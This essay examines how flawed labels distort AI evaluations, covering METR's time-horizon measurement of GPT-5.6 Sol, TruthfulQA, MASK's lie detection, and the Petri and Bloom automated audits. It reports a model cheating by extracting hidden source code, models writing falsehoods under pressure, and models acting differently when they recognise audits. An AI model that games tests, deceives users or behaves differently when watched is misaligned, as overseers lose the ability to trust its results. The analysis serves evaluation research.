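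Publishing everything is risky because detailed notes on each item can end up in training data and reveal the answers. A developer could avoid this by publishing the verdicts for retired items and letting an outside auditor inspect the rest. An audit trail can also give false reassurance if the auditors checked only items that models had failed, so they need to state how they chose their sample.

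When a benchmark uses a judge, the record behind a score can be short. Model Y's entry could list the raw score of 71.2 per cent and the corrected score of 66 per cent, with an interval of 62 to 71. It would also include the basis for the correction, which was a sample of 200 random outputs from the released version. The judge failed 7 of the 132 correct outputs and passed 17 of the 68 wrong ones. Anyone who prefers another method can redo the correction from those four counts.

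### Revised labels and old scores

Correcting the labels themselves means that scores from before and after can't be compared. Some people will mistake the effect of the new labels for progress, as may have happened when GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath doubled after Epoch AI corrected the problems.

It can be reasonable to leave minor label errors alone for a while. If a benchmark is meant to track change over several years and the models tested on it score far below the ceiling, a constant flaw may do less harm than changing the benchmark every month. This no longer holds once the flaw is as large as the differences people want to measure.

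Developers can limit the disruption by collecting corrections into numbered versions and scoring the same models on the old and new versions. *Measuring what Matters* recommends making this comparison and documenting every change to a reused dataset. If only the answer key has changed and the developer has kept the models' outputs, a program can mark them again in minutes. Rescoring takes more work when the instructions have changed, as in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, because each model has to attempt the task again. Some older models will no longer be available by then, and their scores should be listed separately under the version they were tested on.

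## What do unvalidated labels do to safety evaluations?

A clerk who doubts the label on a library letter can check it by redoing the sum, but there may be no equivalent check for a label about a model's honesty or intentions. A careful human reader may have to guess, just as the judge does.

Mistakes in safety evaluations also matter more, because developers use the results to decide whether to release a model. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it warned that flawed evaluations "can give a false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and benchmark scores are often part of the evidence.

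Which errors are dangerous depends on what a pass means. False passes make a model look safer than it is when the test measures whether it refuses harmful requests, but false fails have that effect when the test measures dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model completes 60 per cent of a set of cyberattack tasks. One model completes 65 per cent, but the tests reject 15 per cent of its correct solutions and accept no wrong ones. It scores about 55 per cent, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. The developer would have good reason to look for these errors if they lowered its score on a coding leaderboard, but here they spare it from having to add safeguards.

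### One model, three time horizons

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR labelled those runs:

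| Label for a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. The Decoder points out that, depending on the rule chosen, Sol ranks either below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

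A few labels can have this much influence because there is little data on long tasks. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures at different task lengths and finds the length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

Suppose a much smaller suite has ten 8-hour tasks and ten 32-hour tasks. A model honestly completes eight of the 8-hour tasks and two of the 32-hour tasks, and cheats on another five of the 32-hour tasks. If those five count as failures, a logistic curve fitted to the two success rates against the logarithm of task length crosses 50 per cent at 16 hours. Discarding them moves the crossing to 23 hours. Counting them as successes moves it to about 280 hours, almost nine times the length of the longest task.

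Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but underestimates the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have done properly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets the result by any means, but finding an answer in hidden files doesn't show that a model can do a week of engineering. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. All three rules depend on METR detecting the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success.

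METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. To assess the risk, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, but the other benchmark scores also depend on labels, and METR doesn't name those benchmarks in its post.

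OpenAI also had to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### TruthfulQA and the difference between truth and honesty

Cheating at least leaves traces that METR can look for. Dishonesty is harder to label, and some widely used benchmarks label something else instead.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. Each question has a list of true and false reference answers. When models answer in their own words, a person or a model trained as a grader decides whether each answer is true.

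TruthfulQA's labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it, so they don't measure honesty. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is marked wrong, while one that gives the correct answer is marked right even if it would lie to a customer to close a sale. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for often treating such scores as measures of honesty. Larger models now tend to do better on TruthfulQA, which may only mean that they know more.

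Many questions in the multiple-choice version could also be answered from the options alone. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory choose the right answer this way 79.6 per cent of the time. One of its rules eliminates any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be right. When the question is whether water can be turned into wine, the options that credit Jesus or a miracle both imply the plain "yes", which leaves only "yes" and "no". Another rule picks the option least like the others. When Turner had a language model apply the rules, it chose correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with 22 per cent for random guessing.

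This proves that the shortcut exists, but not that models were using it. TruthfulQA's makers responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer to each question. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it, which they took as a sign that the extra options hadn't been giving the answer away. That is weak evidence, because guessing gets half of the new questions right. The close correlation between models' scores on the two versions is more reassuring.

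### How MASK labels a lie

An evaluator who labels an output as a lie is claiming that the model believes something else. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement that would benefit from a lower figure. It then answers three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. A judge extracts the figure or yes-or-no answer from each reply, and a program compares the results. If the neutral answers are consistent but the press statement contradicts them, the program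 records a lie.

The program records "no belief" if the neutral answers contradict each other and an evasion if the press statement is vague, and it counts neither as a lie. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues therefore report evasions separately as well. No model they show was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Among the ten models whose lie rates they list, all from early 2025 or before, the rates ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2.

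To check the judge, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and recalculated the verdicts, which matched the automated ones 86.4 per cent of the time. The study covered 30 models, so the sample averaged about five examples per model, far too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for all of them. GPT-4o's lie rate was 1.6 points higher than DeepSeek-R1's, so a small difference in the judge's error rates between the two models could have reversed their order.

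The check also covers only whether the judge read the replies correctly, not whether the model intended to deceive, which Ren and colleagues say they built into the scenarios instead of testing. In one of the six categories, the label doesn't rest on a measured belief either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these examples have no neutral questions. The system prompt (background instructions that the user doesn't see) gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else, so the label assumes that the model believes that fact.

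### Role-play, changed beliefs and reflexes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda question that assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue, and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would label this a lie. But an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying, and the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction.

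Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted suspicion, so the answers don't prove that a model regards the scene as fiction while replying.

A prompt can also change what a model believes, at least judging by its behaviour. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. With MASK prompts, by contrast, the model almost always stopped role-playing when told that it could. If Gemini really had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was an honest mistake, but an evaluator who compared the claim with Gemini's answer in a neutral conversation would still label it a lie.

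Even a false statement that contradicts a stable belief may not be strategic. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. A single output isn't enough to tell, so an evaluator can change the situation, for example by making the listener sceptical, and see whether the behaviour changes.

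In another example, the user states a harmful purpose and demands a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. An early version of one dataset, since revised, labelled a wrong letter as deception if the model normally knew the answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so these answers were poor examples of deception.

These objections matter most to researchers who build deception detectors, tools meant to recognise when a model intends to deceive. If many examples labelled deceptive are really fiction, a detector that correctly ignores them will appear to fail. The objections matter less to someone who receives a false press statement, which does the same harm whatever the model intended. Ren and colleagues also tried to exclude obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that might change a model's beliefs. A MASK score is therefore reasonable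 evidence of how readily a model writes falsehoods under pressure, but poor evidence of strategic intent. This distinction matters in practice because the AI company xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework, as Smith and colleagues note.

Evaluators can instead take labels from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for current models. But it labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write down its intent. A detector that did well on these labels might recognise only deception that appears in the written reasoning.

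METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded misbehaviour can mean either that the models have improved or that the labels no longer capture it.

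### How well have people checked the judges?

Developers increasingly look for such behaviour with automated audits. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), one model plays the user and simulates the tested model's surroundings, such as a company's email system. A judge then rates the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, including deception of the user. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

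Neither Petri's launch post nor the post for the updated version, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), reports how often the judge agrees with people. In the launch post, when the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 also rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. The updated version averages scores from three judges from different companies, which dilutes a judge's bias towards its own company's models.

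Anthropic warns that the judge may miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless behaviour, and strongly recommends reading a representative sample of transcripts by hand when exploring a new area.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) did compare its judge's scores with human scores. Bloom is a related tool that generates many scenarios to measure one behaviour and reports the share of transcripts that the judge scores 7 or higher out of 10. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they note gave both models an advantage.

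With 40 transcripts, the 95 per cent interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.93. The sample contains only three or four transcripts per behaviour. If a judge gave the right verdict on all three transcripts about sabotage, its error rate for sabotage could still be as high as 63 per cent.

Rank correlation also doesn't detect a constant error. If a judge scored every transcript two points lower than people did, the correlation would still be 1, but the judge would miss every transcript that people scored 7 or 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two extremes. They found no pattern in the few serious disagreements.

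Their other check does not require human labels. They instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering the user, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the instructed models than to the ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour when a model displays it strongly, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle cases or that a reported rate of 10 per cent is accurate.

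Other safety evaluations have used samples of similar size, far smaller than the 1,000 responses that people labelled for Meguimtsop and colleagues. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, six people labelled 90 responses between them. Their agreement with the judge (kappa 0.71) was lower than their agreement with each other (0.76). *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tests whether instructing models to pursue profit makes them behave worse. Two people labelled 100 of its results, and both agreed more closely with the panel of judges (kappas of 0.71 and 0.81) than with each other (0.68).

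*The Profit Alignment Problem* reports a main effect of 6.8 percentage points, but this could be partly an artefact if the judges made more mistakes in some conditions than in others. A sample of 100 is too small to rule this out. Even if it were split into only two groups of 50, with an error rate of about 10 per cent in each, the difference between the error rates would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. When the judges rescored all 3,600 trials without seeing the models' reasoning, the effect barely changed, at 6.7 points. This shows that the reasoning wasn't swaying the judges, but it doesn't show that their verdicts were right.

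A correct label can still mislead if the model behaves differently outside the test. Anthropic warns that many capable models recognise audits and may act more cautiously during them. In a study from March 2026, Anthropic showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. In scenarios about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the judge chose the audit as the real one 4.6 per cent of the time. Giving Petri real system prompts, tools and code raised this to 32.8 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected if the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart.

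### When a rough label is better than none

Developers know these labels are imperfect but argue that the alternative is worse. Anthropic says that without an automated judge, researchers would have to read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, many tens of thousands of tokens long. A team that can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build evaluations of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models.

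This argument is strong when the purpose is to find problems. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception, and the judge flags 12 of them along with 30 harmless ones. A researcher who reads the 42 flagged transcripts finds 12 real cases, whereas reading 42 at random would probably turn up only one. She spends some time on false alarms, but she doesn't have to trust the judge because she confirms each case herself. Anthropic recommends Petri for this kind of use and says it is neither primarily a benchmark nor a substitute for careful human review.

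Anthropic considers Petri's scores informative mainly for comparing models, which is reasonable if the judge makes the same errors on every model. GPT-5's leniency towards OpenAI's models suggests that this isn't always true.

The argument is weakest when a developer treats a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release. The judge in this example missed eight deceptive transcripts, and reading the flagged ones would not uncover them. The developer would also need people to read a random sample of the other 958. A sample of 300 would probably contain two or three of the eight. If the readers found no deception in the sample, that would suggest the judge had missed it in at most about 1 per cent of the unflagged transcripts.

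Even those readers can't observe what the model intended. They can only check whether it contradicted a fact in its records or an answer it gave elsewhere. A developer who relies on their labels can report how often the model made such false statements in the scenarios tested, but would need other evidence to claim that it has no tendency to deceive.
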